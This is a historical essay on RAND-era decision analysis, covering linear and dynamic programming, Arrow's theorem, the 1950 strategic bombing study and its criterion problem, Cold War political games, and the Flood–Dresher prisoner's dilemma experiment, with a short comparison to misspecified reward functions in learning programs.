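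When George Dantzig gave an early talk on linear programming, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected, "But we all know the world is nonlinear." Von Neumann answered for the nervous Dantzig that people should use the method if their problem satisfied its axioms and not otherwise. Dantzig later conceded that the world is nonlinear, but pointed out that linear inequalities can approximate many nonlinear relations.

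Von Neumann had by then supplied a link to game theory. When Dantzig visited him in October 1947 and sketched the problem on a blackboard, he exclaimed "Oh that!" and lectured for an hour and a half. He conjectured that linear programs and zero-sum games were equivalent. The attacker's problem at North and South shows the connection. Let *v* be the gain that he can guarantee and *p* his chance of going North:

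maximize *v*
subject to *v* ≤ 2(1 − *p*), *v* ≤ 4*p* and 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1.

The answer is again *p* = 1/3 and *v* = 4/3, and the dual gives the defender's odds. The evidence for this link is unusually good, because the same people used the same mathematics in both fields, and Dantzig's report of January 1948 proved the result that von Neumann had outlined. Albert Tucker, who led the Princeton group that developed the theory further, found nothing about it in von Neumann's own writing, so historians depend on Dantzig's memory for the conversation itself.

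The program represents the defender as two inequalities, and the attacker maximizes under constraints, as the airlift planner does. The historian Paul Erickson, whose book Weintraub reviews, argues that military research turned the theory of two-person zero-sum games into a theory of optimization, although game theory's founders had wanted an alternative to the simple optimization they found in economics. By 1948, the same mathematics served for maximizing a quantity and for beating an opponent. But the airlift problem has no enemy, and anyone can use linear programming without thinking of the world as a contest.

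### Dynamic programming and stochastic games

The mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked at RAND from the late 1940s, studied decisions whose results depend partly on chance. A plan that fixes every action in advance works badly in such cases, so he looked for a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state. His method, dynamic programming, rests on the observation that whatever state the first action leads to, the later actions must be the best ones from there. In 1957 he published a book on the method and a paper on what he called a Markovian decision process, now usually called a Markov decision process. In such a process, the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

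Consider an aircraft that is either ready or damaged. If it is ready, its commander can fly it for a reward of 10, with an even chance of damage, or rest it for a reward of 4. Repair takes one turn and earns nothing. Each turn's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the same reward one turn earlier, which is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that the whole business ends after any turn. Writing *V* for the value of a ready aircraft under the best policy, and 0.9*V* for the value of a damaged one, Bellman's equation is

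*V* = the larger of 10 + 0.9(½*V* + ½ × 0.9*V*) and 4 + 0.9*V*.

If the commander always flies, *V* = 10 + 0.855*V*, so *V* = 10/0.145, or about 69. If he always rests the aircraft, *V* = 4 + 0.9*V*, so *V* = 40. Resting for one turn and always flying after that is worth about 66, so flying every time is best.

Now suppose that each instance of damage also brings a loss *c*, perhaps injuries to the crew, which the reward leaves out. Flying is then worth (10 − *c*/2)/0.145, which falls below 40 once *c* is more than 8.4. At *c* = 8.4 the omitted loss averages only 4.2 a flight, but it recurs every time the aircraft comes back damaged, and this is enough to eliminate flying's lead of 29. With this misspecified objective, solving the equation still gives flying as the better choice.

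Reinforcement learning, a later branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, uses the same mathematics. The aircraft's commander maximizes a quantity in the face of chance, but has no opponent. Lloyd Shapley, who worked on game theory at Princeton and RAND, had published a version with an opponent in 1953. In his stochastic games, two players choose at the same time, and their choices together determine both the payoff and the odds of the next state. Solving one means replacing "the larger of" in Bellman's equation with the minimax value of a small zero-sum game in each state. If the enemy has only one possible action, the game becomes a Markov decision process. Bellman's first article on dynamic programming appeared in 1952 and his article on Markovian decision processes in 1957, so the versions with and without an opponent developed during the same period.

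### A nation's utility function

All these methods assume that someone has a single, consistent set of preferences. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, another version of his memoir, Dantzig (1983) observed that real planning tends to be ad hoc because there are many special-interest groups. Olaf Helmer, a philosopher at RAND, had raised a similar problem with Arrow. RAND's analysts were applying game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, but von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived the utility functions they used for individuals, and Helmer asked what a country's utility function could be.

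Arrow told Kelly that he had replied quickly, thinking economists had already dealt with this through Abram Bergson's "social welfare function", which combines individual utilities into one score for society. Helmer asked him to write it up. Arrow started from people's rankings, because he thought utility numbers only expressed rankings, and tried combining them by majority vote.

Suppose a country's air force, treasury and foreign ministry rank three policies:

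| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force | Bombers | Missiles | Treaty |
| Treasury | Missiles | Treaty | Bombers |
| Foreign ministry | Treaty | Bombers | Missiles |

Two of the three prefer bombers to missiles, two prefer missiles to a treaty, and two prefer a treaty to bombers. No utility function fits these majority preferences, because bombers would need a higher number than missiles, missiles a higher number than a treaty, and a treaty a higher number than bombers. The Marquis de Condorcet had described the paradox in the eighteenth century. Arrow had come across it independently while studying how shareholders with different expectations could choose a firm's investments, and had found it a nuisance.

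He tried other voting rules, failed each time, and then proved that every rule must fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes the question as which procedures can derive a social ordering from people's preferences. In its modern form, the theorem concerns at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. It shows that no rule can do all of the following:

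- turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete group ranking without circles
- put one option above another whenever everyone does
- rank any two options using only how people rank those two
- avoid having a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail

Arrow told Kelly that the key was to see how dictatorship "propagates itself". Suppose the treasury gets its way on missiles over a treaty even when both other departments disagree. Suppose also that it ranks missiles first, a treaty second and bombers third, while the others put the treaty first. The country then prefers missiles to a treaty, because the treasury prevails, and a treaty to bombers, because everyone does. To avoid a cycle, it must prefer missiles to bombers. But the other departments could rank missiles and bombers either way, so the treasury prevails on that pair too. The same reasoning extends its power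 to every pair. The rest of the proof uses a cycle like the one in the table to show that somebody must have this power over at least one pair. The mathematician Julian Blau found a mistake in Arrow's original proof about eight years later, but the theorem as now stated is sound.

Groups can still choose consistently in some cases despite the theorem. Majority voting works if the options lie on a line, say from left to right, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Arrow discovered this at the Cowles Commission, an economics institute in Chicago, but then found that the economist Duncan Black had published it. A rule that also uses how strongly people feel can avoid the theorem's conclusion too, but it needs a way to compare strength of feeling between people, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern scales don't provide.

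Dimand (2023), in *The emergence of social choice at the Cowles Commission, 1948-1952*, finds that an influential reminiscence by Arrow has confused the history of the theorem, because he misremembered both when he spent his summer at RAND and when he presented the theorem to the Econometric Society. Dimand places the RAND stay in the summer of 1948, during Arrow's two years at Cowles, where economists were intensely concerned with using theory to guide the economy. Herrade Igersheim, in the abstract of a talk at the University of Lausanne, supports that date with Arrow's RAND report on the theorem, dated 26 September 1948. The case for RAND's influence is therefore good but limited. Arrow got the problem from Helmer's question, but he brought the rankings and the voting paradox from his studies in New York.

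Analysts continued to give each nation a single payoff. In Dalkey's 1964 nuclear war game, each side had one function that weighed the damage it inflicted against the damage it suffered. Dalkey described this function as probably a vast oversimplification of national aims.

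## RAND's bomber study and the choice of objectives, 1949–1960

RAND's first big attempt to reduce a war to one score was a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union. In 1947 RAND's director, Frank Collbohm, put the mathematician Edwin Paxson in charge, and in 1950 Paxson's team completed the *Strategic Bombing Systems Analysis*. With systems analysis, RAND extended operations research to long-range choices, such as which bombers to build. The study was still classified when Szalai (2014), in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, pieced together its history from Air Force files, interviews and the work of historians with access to RAND's papers. Much of what outsiders know about the model is therefore second-hand.

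### The study and its recommendation

Paxson began by asking which bombing system would do the most damage to the enemy for a given sum of money. After a request from Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, he also set a limit on the fissile material available for atomic bombs. According to an Air Force memorandum that Szalai quotes, the team's final problem was to choose the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in an opening strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed sum to buy, operate and maintain a force for four years. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, writes that the analysis totally ignored how little fissile material the country had. The memorandum is better evidence that the analysis did include a limit, though the limit may have been generous.

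The computation was enormous for its time. Banzhaf (2013) reports in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* that the team used hundreds of equations to compare over 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers, and simulated a game for each encounter with enemy defences. RAND had first modelled these encounters in a special room for air combat research. The simulated duels gave kill rates of 60%, although experience in the Second World War suggested that 2% was more realistic.

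Paxson's team recommended a turboprop, a plane whose turbine engines turn propellers. It would weigh 170,000 pounds and cruise at 400 knots. The Air Force wanted the B-52, a jet that weighed nearly twice as much and cost more. The cheaper turboprops would fly in groups of ten and overwhelm Soviet defences with their numbers. Many would be decoys without nuclear weapons. The Soviets would shoot down many of the planes, but the bombs would reach their targets.

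The objective function gave no weight to the crews' lives, apparently because the team saw no way to quantify them. Because the study covered only one strike, it also gave no value to bringing a crew home for the next mission. Banzhaf notes, however, that the team also ran three alternative models, one of which minimized lives lost per unit of damage.

An invented example shows how much can depend on the zero. A budget of 1,200 buys either 600 propeller planes, 40% of which get through the defences, or 200 jets, 80% of which get through. Each plane carries six people, who die if it does not get through.

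| | Planes that get through | Planes lost | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 propeller planes | 240 | 360 | 2,160 |
| 200 jets | 160 | 40 | 240 |

Let the score be the number of planes that get through minus *w* times the number of lives lost. The propeller planes score 240 − 2,160*w* and the jets score 160 − 240*w*. At *w* = 0 the propeller planes score 80 higher. The scores are equal when 80 = 1,920*w*, so the jets score higher once a life counts for more than 1/24 of a plane that gets through. Choosing the propeller planes means accepting 24 more deaths for each extra plane that gets through.

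A ratio doesn't settle the matter either, because the same facts favor different planes depending on whether the ratio counts money or lives. For each plane that gets through, the propeller planes cost 5 and lose nine lives, while the jets cost 7.5 and lose one and a half.

### The Air Force's reaction

RAND briefed the Air Force's leaders in January 1950, and then more than two hundred officers and officials. The writer Fred Kaplan later wrote that "Air Force officers, almost all of whom were pilots, hated the study." The Air University complained in a review that the planes sacrificed quality for quantity, and objected that "People are not expendable like machines."

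Szalai's evidence is more mixed. Edward Quade, Paxson's deputy, recalled that the Air Force liked the study and its careful method but thought the answer absurd. An internal memorandum of April 1950 praised its "lucid and scientific presentation" and accepted the conclusion within RAND's assumptions, but found those assumptions too narrow for planning. Even General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, had wavered, telling RAND in November 1949 that the Air Force might be better off with large numbers of slow "boxcars", all carrying radar-jamming equipment. But he doubted the engine costs and sent RAND back to the Air Force command that had supplied them. That command replied that its figures had been wrong and that jets were not so much more expensive after all. Collbohm and Paxson suspected it of changing the numbers to protect the jet.

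The complaint about the crews was one of eight that Szalai lists. Critics also objected that the study ignored the coming hydrogen bomb, used old data on aircraft, and assumed one wave of attack when the war plans called for several. Officers disliked the fixed budget because they hoped to expand a young service competing with the Navy for money. Generals who had already settled on the B-52 had reason to object to any study that recommended something else, so their anger is poor evidence that the objective was wrong. RAND's own economists agreed with the complaint about the crews, which is better evidence.

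In September 1950 RAND issued a follow-up report with three options, and the Air Force adopted the jet. The Air Force had noticed that the score left out its own crews, but none of the eight complaints was that it also left out the lives of people in Soviet cities. An omission is much harder to spot when the analyst and the customer both make it.

### The criterion problem

RAND's economists used the term "criterion problem" for what Williams had called "criterion-trouble", the difficulty of choosing an objective function that reflects what the decision-maker wants. One of them, Jack Hirshleifer, criticized the bomber study in an internal memorandum in 1950, and Banzhaf describes his two main criticisms. The first was that the study did not need to limit the supply of fissile material. A limit would make sense for a war next month, but a planner looking years ahead can spend part of the budget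 on producing more. Because Paxson's model combined a large budget with a fixed supply of bombs, there was little to spend the extra money on except planes that carried no bombs, which helps to explain the decoys.

Hirshleifer's second criticism was that prices were missing. A firm can maximize profit because its sales and its costs are both in dollars. The bomber study had to combine dollars, planes and crews, with no market price for a crew. The cost of training a replacement gave a first estimate, but Hirshleifer pointed out that even if replacing a man cost $10,000, the country might prefer to lose $15,000 worth of machines and save him.

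Edward Barlow, who led RAND's next big study, on air defence, drew a more general lesson in 1950, warning that systems analysts tend not to seriously consider whatever they can't yet quantify. RAND had cut his own first proposal for the study, which was full of mathematics, from 100 pages to 16.

Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economists, put more of the blame for poor criteria on habit. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (Hitch 1953), he observed that analysts apparently chose a criterion by adopting the first plausible payoff function that occurred to them. If several occurred to them, they tried them all and compromised among the results. He thought that calculating with the wrong criterion amounted to answering the wrong question. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (Hitch 1956), he suggested that able scientists were so casual about criteria because they considered value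 judgments unscientific and therefore not quite respectable. He added that some fell back on one of two fallacies Professor Koopman had described in an address to fellow operations researchers. "Authorititis" was letting the customer choose the criterion, and "mechanitis" was having a machine optimize every criterion in turn as a substitute for thought.

In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953), Hitch's colleague Roland McKean explained why even a careful analyst will get the criterion partly wrong. He described a criterion as a practical stand-in for what people would really like to maximize. A firm wants profits over many years but can't predict how each delivery method will affect them, so it settles for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours. McKean also told of a motorcycle policeman near Chicago who judged his own speed by how fast he was gaining on a speeding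 car. When the car suddenly accelerated, he concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off to see what was wrong.

### Remedies and their limits

RAND's first remedy was to study smaller problems. In 1951 six of its economists, including Hirshleifer and Hitch, recommended working on problems that did not require weighing dollars against lives. Hitch called this sub-optimization, which meant choosing the best answer to part of a problem while taking the rest as given. According to Hounshell, RAND abandoned its search for a general theory of air warfare and had great success with narrower studies, such as one on where to base bombers.

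It is hard to find a part of a problem that an analyst can safely study separately. Hitch thought an analyst could compare bigger bombers with aerial refuelling as ways to extend range from American bases, because the choice had few important effects elsewhere. The choice between American and overseas bases was harder to separate, because overseas bases also mattered to allies and to the rest of the Air Force. McKean warned that a department can become more efficient by its own measure and still reduce the firm's profits.

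In 1956, Hitch gave the example of a navy that judges the warships around a convoy by how likely they are to stop submarines getting past them. The navy could get a perfect score by keeping every ship in harbour, because the criterion leaves out the warships' purpose, which is to get cargo across the Atlantic. If staying in harbour is ruled out, the best answer is to pack the warships very densely around a few convoys, and then perhaps too little cargo gets across. Another constraint could prohibit that too, but Hitch told analysts to beware of criteria that needed repeated constraints to avoid absurd results.

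The example of the invented bombers shows why such patches are weak. Suppose a planner leaves lives out of the score but forbids any plan that loses more than 1,200 people. The highest-scoring plan is then 300 propeller planes and 100 jets, which gets 200 planes through and loses exactly 1,200 people. It loses as many as the rule allows because saving a life still adds nothing to the score.

Another remedy was to present the trade-off and let officers choose: 240 planes get through with 2,160 lives lost, 200 with 1,200 lost, or 160 with 240 lost. The six economists pointed out that any choice implies a rate of exchange between planes and lives. An officer who picks the jets over the propeller planes values a life at 1/24 of a plane or more. The economists wanted designers to learn that rate early if possible, but doubted they could for bomber crews. By 1960 Hitch and McKean preferred showing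 the trade-offs, because they knew of no generally valid price for a life. A list of trade-offs reveals more than a single answer, but it still covers only what someone has decided to measure.

Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, wrote a doctoral thesis in 1963 under the economist Thomas Schelling, who had worked at RAND. Carlson used the Air Force's past spending to infer what it would pay to save a pilot's life. An ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber implied a minimum of $1.17 million to $9 million per life, depending on the assumptions, while the rules on when to abandon a faulty aircraft implied a minimum of $270,000. Because these are minimums, they don't contradict each other, but they leave a planner with a very wide choice of how much weight to give a pilot's life.

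In 1968 Schelling asked instead what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. Suppose each of a million people would pay $10 to cut that risk by one in 500,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average two fewer people would die, which comes to $5 million a life. This price reflects the preferences of the people at risk, not their commanders. Economists call this price the value of a statistical life, and governments use it to assess road safety and air pollution.

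The last remedy was to treat the objective as open to revision during the study. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, argued that there is no essential difference between means and ends, since each end serves some higher one, and that analysts should help to clarify objectives at high levels as well as low ones. His colleague Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, illustrated the need for revision with the B-36 bomber. An objective function written for the plane in 1941 would have been out of date several times before the plane was ready. The Air Force conceived it that year as insurance against the loss of Britain. By 1943 the plane was insurance against failure in the Pacific, and after the war it was insurance against trouble in getting foreign bases. Then the atomic bomb made bombing from another continent far more worthwhile.

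Revising a study's criterion raises the question of who has the final say. Hitch did not want the customer to dictate the criterion. Quade wrote in 1963 that an analyst, like a doctor, should listen to the patient's symptoms but not let the patient's self-diagnosis override professional judgment. In the bomber study, though, the customer was the one who insisted that something was missing.

### Hitch on uncertainty and opponents

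Even with a good criterion, an analyst still needs a way to score a plan whose result depends on chance or on an enemy. Hitch (1955) took up this problem in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, a lecture based on talks to Air Force audiences. He first dismissed relying on best guesses. If a study rests on ten guesses, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 0.6%.

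Hitch's main example was a bomber force that works best from overseas bases and very badly without them. To illustrate his argument with invented scores, suppose there is an 80% chance of keeping the bases.

| | Bases kept | Bases lost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers that need overseas bases | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Long-range bombers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Overseas bombers that can also refuel in the air | 95 | 38 | 83.6 |

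In the first two rows alone, the bombers that need the bases have the higher average, although there is one chance in five that they will be useless. Hitch thought that maximizing the average outcome could be reckless in this way because it gives the wrong weight to very good and very bad results. Averaging utilities would avoid this fault, but he thought analysts could rarely assign objective utilities to such outcomes. He added that averages suit a game against nature but not one against an intelligent opponent. An enemy who knows that the bombers need the bases may attack the bases first, and then the 80% is no longer a sound estimate.

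The minimax rule selects the long-range bombers, whose worst score is 40. Hitch said this would be good enough if we were playing a two-person constant-sum game, "but we never are," except perhaps at the lowest operational level, where a fighter pilot trying to shoot down a bomber may come close. Elsewhere he found the rule too conservative because it doesn't exploit an enemy's mistakes. Wohlstetter's 1958 lecture likewise listed avoiding mutual destruction as a point on which the two sides agreed.

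Some of the rule's advocates proposed minimizing regret instead, the gap between the result and the best result one could have had. The overseas bombers' largest regret is 40, when the bases are lost, and the long-range bombers' is 60, when the bases are kept, so minimizing regret means choosing the overseas bombers. Hitch considered this less foolishly cautious than minimax when the only opponent is nature, but thought that military problems almost always involve a real opponent.

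He had no general rule. He preferred to invent a better option, like the one in the third row, which is nearly the best whether or not the bases survive. Failing that, the analyst could work out the cost of insurance, such as adding some long-range aircraft to the force, and leave the choice to the Air Force. If decision-makers wanted different things, the analyst should tell them which system suited each aim and not pretend that there was one right answer.

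Hitch still found game theory useful. He and most people would have used extra defences to protect more targets. Game theory showed that they should mainly strengthen the targets already defended, because a weaker attacker has to concentrate on the most valuable ones. Hitch could accept this as a hint about good deployments without believing that the whole conflict was constant-sum.

### The comparison with a misspecified reward

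A programmer who leaves something important out of a reward function, the score a learning program is trained to increase, makes the same mathematical mistake as Paxson's team. Whatever the formula omits has a weight of zero, so a maximizer will sacrifice any amount of it for a slightly higher score. A programmer who then adds prohibitions one by one is in the position Hitch described in his convoy example.

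Paxson's computers, however, compared configurations that his team had defined, whereas a learning program may find behaviour that nobody had considered. The generals also had a chance to reject the bomber study's recommendation, and they did so before anyone built the planes. When a program acts on its score, people have no such chance unless its designers provide one.

Banzhaf traces the study's consequences for the pricing of life, and Szalai traces those for nuclear strategy, but neither connects the study to reward failures in AI. A document that does so may exist. Without one, the resemblance between the study and those failures is not evidence of influence.

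There is better evidence that the study influenced the mathematics of maximizing a score. *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, credits Paxson's project and others of the early 1950s with a significant part of the motivation for dynamic programming. RAND needed the method to examine parts of the bomber force, including the decoys, and reinforcement learning shares its mathematics. The history does not support a link between RAND's warnings about choosing the score and the people who later wrote reward functions.

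## War games with human players, 1950–1966

Paxson's bomber study represented the Soviet defences with equations. In a war game, somebody has to play the Soviet side, and the designers must either set that side's aims in the rules or let the player choose them.

In the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel, players could choose how to pursue their aims but not the aims themselves. Lieutenant Georg von Reisswitz published the rules in 1824. Blocks on a detailed map stood for troops, and the officers on each side gave written orders to an umpire. The umpire moved the blocks, showed each side only what its troops could have seen, and rolled dice to work out losses from fire. His opening scenario gave each side a task, such as holding a bridge until nightfall, and whoever carried out the task won.

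### RAND's two Cold War Games

Games about politics as well as battle were still a novelty in the 1950s. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, told the Army War College that people raised their eyebrows at grown men playing them. RAND had two such games in the mid-1950s, and its staff called both the Cold War Game. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, reconstructed them from RAND's archives.

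The mathematics division designed the first game, guided by Mood and Helmer. Its players jointly managed 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, stir up strikes and rebellions, acquire bases, and fight conventional or atomic wars. Helmer wanted experts to use their judgment when writing the rules, not when playing. A player, he said, "acts as something like an analogue computer", taking the place of a black box. The term was too common by then for its use to show Wiener's influence.

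Mood hoped that games like this would test war plans, which required rules simple enough for players to repeat the same situation. His colleague Robert Specht saw that adding enough detail to make a game realistic soon made it too complicated to repeat. Mood expected computers to help by taking over the players' minor decisions, and RAND later tried replacing the players altogether.

The mathematicians' game led to nuclear war several times. In one early round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran a made-up Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of imaginary time and ended when atomic war broke out.

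RAND's social scientists thought the politics in this game were ridiculous. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues designed a rival game, which RAND played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round took nearly all of its teams' working time for a month, and three senior diplomats took part. There were American, Soviet and Western European teams. Three referees controlled the game, and a committee called Nature supplied events that no government controls, such as a famine or the death of a leader.

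A team made a move by writing down what its government would do and when. It could add its reasons, the results it expected, and which other governments should know. The referees decided whether the government's laws and weapons would allow the move, and the team could argue with them. The referees then told the other teams about all or part of the move, or misled them about it. The other teams wrote their replies, and the process repeated. The referees awarded no points. They could take everyone back to an earlier date to find out where a different choice would have led.

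Three Americans, the diplomat Edward Page and the RAND specialists Raymond Garthoff and Robert Tucker, decided what the Soviet side wanted in the last round. Their instructions were to do what they thought Moscow would do. The American team, however, could try any strategy it thought best, even one that no real administration would adopt. Experts on the Soviet Union were a better guide to Soviet aims than invented payoffs, but the game could not correct a mistake that American experts shared. Goldsen, one of the designers, thought the communists were more patient than Americans and more willing to sacrifice lives for a few chosen aims. Emery grants that this may have been a projection.

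The Soviet team surprised its opponents by pursuing a "peaceful" foreign policy while it kept modernizing its forces, and the Western allies began to quarrel. The European players didn't want to pay for new weapons until someone convinced them that the plans for using the weapons made sense, and the French team exasperated the Americans by repeatedly changing its commitments.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, reported that players felt a "crushing responsibility" and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the officials they had criticized. Emery attributes the difference between the two games to how realistic they were. He argues that the social scientists' game engaged players' ethical intuitions by making them feel the weight of their decisions, whereas the mathematicians' game reduced a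 nuclear attack to a few percentages, so players could launch one without feeling much. However, he found no explicit moral argument in the records of either game.

The explanation is plausible, but the two games differed in too many ways to test it. The Soviet players in the second game had to predict what Moscow would do, and Moscow had never used the bomb, so an accurate prediction would look like restraint whatever the players felt. In one class of attack in the mathematicians' game, a country that had not been hit that year could destroy half of its target's capital and 30% of its population. If the attacker had already been hit, the figures fell to 30% and 15%. Striking first could therefore halve the deaths from the reply, so cold calculation favoured an early attack. Emery allows that the mathematicians may have been testing the limits of their game or not taking it seriously. RAND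 has recordings of the play, but Emery found no machine there that could play them.

In *Uncertainties in Operations Research*, Hitch (1960) complained about gaming in general: "You never know why the games came out as they did." The reason might be that the game was played too few times, that the players were cleverer or stupider than the people they represented, or that the payoffs were wrong. The same complaint applies to the war games that researchers now run with language models.

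Some further evidence comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which adopted the social scientists' method. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. Of 77 participants in MIT games, 64.9% reported intense or extreme emotional involvement. Bloomfield, who ran the early MIT games, compared leaving a game to waking from a vivid dream. But Pauly found that players mostly cited deterrence, practicality and reputation as reasons for not using nuclear weapons, and seldom morality. Realistic games seem to make people careful, though perhaps for less noble reasons than Emery suggests.

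The designers had modest hopes for political gaming. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) valued it for teaching, for finding research questions, and for testing a strategy before it was tried in practice. Goldhamer had warned at the start that it would not be a quick or effective way to test strategies.

### The Flood–Dresher trial

Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, had tried a much smaller game in January 1950. They asked the economist Armen Alchian to play 100 rounds against John Williams, who later wrote the primer on game theory. In each round the two men chose between two options and communicated nothing but their choices. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives the payoffs in cents, here with Alchian's first and with the modern names for the choices:

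| | Williams defects | Williams cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| Alchian defects | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

Alchian and Williams each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round, which would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. If they had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar.

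They came closer to cooperating. According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Roth reports that Alchian won 40 cents and Williams 65. From these figures one can work out how often they cooperated in the same round. If that happened *a* times, Alchian cooperated alone 68 − *a* times and Williams 78 − *a* times, and Alchian's winnings in cents were

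½*a* − (68 − *a*) + (78 − *a*) = ½*a* + 10.

This equals 40 when *a* = 60. Both players defected in 14 rounds, and in the remaining 26 one defected while the other cooperated. Williams's total of 65 cents is consistent with these counts.

Both men wrote comments as they played. Alchian resented getting the smaller share and sometimes defected to even things up. Williams, who called him "the stinker" in his comments, would defect in the next round to punish him. They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both did in round 100.

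Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people don't generally play equilibrium strategies. In *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood suggested that a principle of splitting the difference would predict bargains better. Nash, whose equilibrium they were testing, wrote to them objecting that the 100 rounds were one large game, in which each player could react to what the other had done, rather than 100 separate small games. He argued that an experimenter can treat the rounds of a zero-sum game as separate, but that the rounds here interacted far too much.

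Nash agreed that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium of the 100-round game. Both players should defect in round 100, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But Nash pointed out that the players would be very close to an equilibrium if each cooperated until the other defected, then defected for the rest of the game. Against a partner who played this way, Alchian could gain at most half a cent over the 100 rounds, and Williams one cent, by defecting in the last round.

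These strategies can be an exact equilibrium if nobody knows when the game will end. Let *d* be the chance that another round follows. Alchian expects to win ½/(1 − *d*) if he always cooperates, and 1 if he defects at once and earns nothing afterwards, so cooperating is at least as good for him when *d* is ½ or more. Williams expects 1/(1 − *d*) from cooperating and 2 + ½*d*/(1 − *d*) from defecting, so for him *d* must be at least ⅔. Neither man can gain by defecting first if *d* is ⅔ or more.

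Nash also predicted that cooperation would look very different if the players kept changing partners and learned nothing about each other's choices until the end. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, ran a similar experiment, pairing students with a new random partner every 60 seconds. When the students made one choice per partner, mutual cooperation soon disappeared. With eight choices per partner it settled at about 30%, and when they could switch at any moment it approached 80%. Earlier results for repeated play were mixed. At RAND, Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, discussed recent experiments in which players seldom cooperated, and attributed the conflicting findings mainly to differences in method between economists and psychologists.

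Tucker, the Princeton mathematician who worked on linear programming, named the game the prisoner's dilemma later in 1950. In his story, the police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

### The critics of zero-sum reasoning

A zero-sum game can't contain a dilemma like this, because no outcome leaves both players worse off than another would. The economist Thomas Schelling therefore thought zero-sum games were a poor model of nearly every real conflict. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he called pure conflict a special case that would arise in a war of extermination, "otherwise not even in war". He argued that winning means gaining by one's own values, not doing better than the opponent. A strike that ruins the employer is not a success for the union,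 and the most successful strike may be one that never takes place. Deterrence also depends on a common interest, because an enemy who expects to be bombed whatever he does has no reason to show restraint.

Schelling called such situations mixed-motive games because the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. He explained them with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each choose where to get off. If Holmes wins by avoiding Moriarty and Moriarty wins by catching him, the game is zero-sum, and each man should be unpredictable. If both win a prize by meeting, each should be as predictable as possible, since players who each toss a coin to choose between two stations will meet only half the time. In the mixed-motive version, both want to meet but each prefers a different station, so they have to bargain, and a player who hides his intentions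 may hurt himself.

The mathematics often can't determine the outcome of such a bargain. Roth describes a problem Schelling put to people in 1957, in which two partners each write down a claim to part of $100 without communicating. Each gets what he claimed if the claims total no more than $100. Otherwise both get nothing. Any two claims that total exactly $100 are an equilibrium, including $99 and $1. But $50 each stands out, and each partner can expect the other to notice it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. He thought the distinction between nuclear and other weapons worked the same way to limit war, since even a very small nuclear weapon crosses a line that everyone can see. A payoff table can't show which answer will stand out, because that depends on what the players have in common. Schelling complained that social scientists had been too willing to treat strategy as a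 branch of mathematics.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg, who later worked at RAND, objected to minimax even in games that really are zero-sum. In a 1956 article on what he called the "reluctant duelist", he argued that the rule suits a man who has been forced into a duel and wants only to limit the damage. Someone who fights by choice hopes to gain by it, and has reason to act on a guess about his opponent. The raid on North and South illustrates his point. If the defender uses the minimax odds, the attacker does equally well wherever he goes, so he needs to randomize only as protection against a defender who can guess what he will do.

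Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, criticized nuclear strategists more broadly in his 1964 book *Strategy and Conscience*. Part of his argument was logical. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who each reason correctly about their own interests do worse than two who don't, so telling people to be rational isn't clear advice. He also denied that strategists could give a nuclear war a meaningful probability, since there had been no series of such wars from which to calculate a frequency. Strategists could answer with Savage's personal probabilities, but the public would then learn only what the strategists believe, not how likely the war is.

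Rapoport objected on moral grounds that strategists take the goal as given and ask only how to prevail. He thought that people who get used to calculating this way stop asking whether they should do it at all. A strategist could reply that refusing to calculate doesn't make a war less likely or less deadly. That is a fair reply about any particular calculation, but it doesn't address Rapoport's point about habits of mind.

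Anatol Rapoport also ran experiments with Albert Chammah in which pairs of people played the Prisoner's Dilemma 350 times. According to Friedman and Oprea's summary, the players cooperated in more than 60% of rounds when the reward for defecting was smallest, and in under 50% when it was largest. The theory that both players should always defect doesn't predict this difference, because under that theory defecting is the right choice in both cases.

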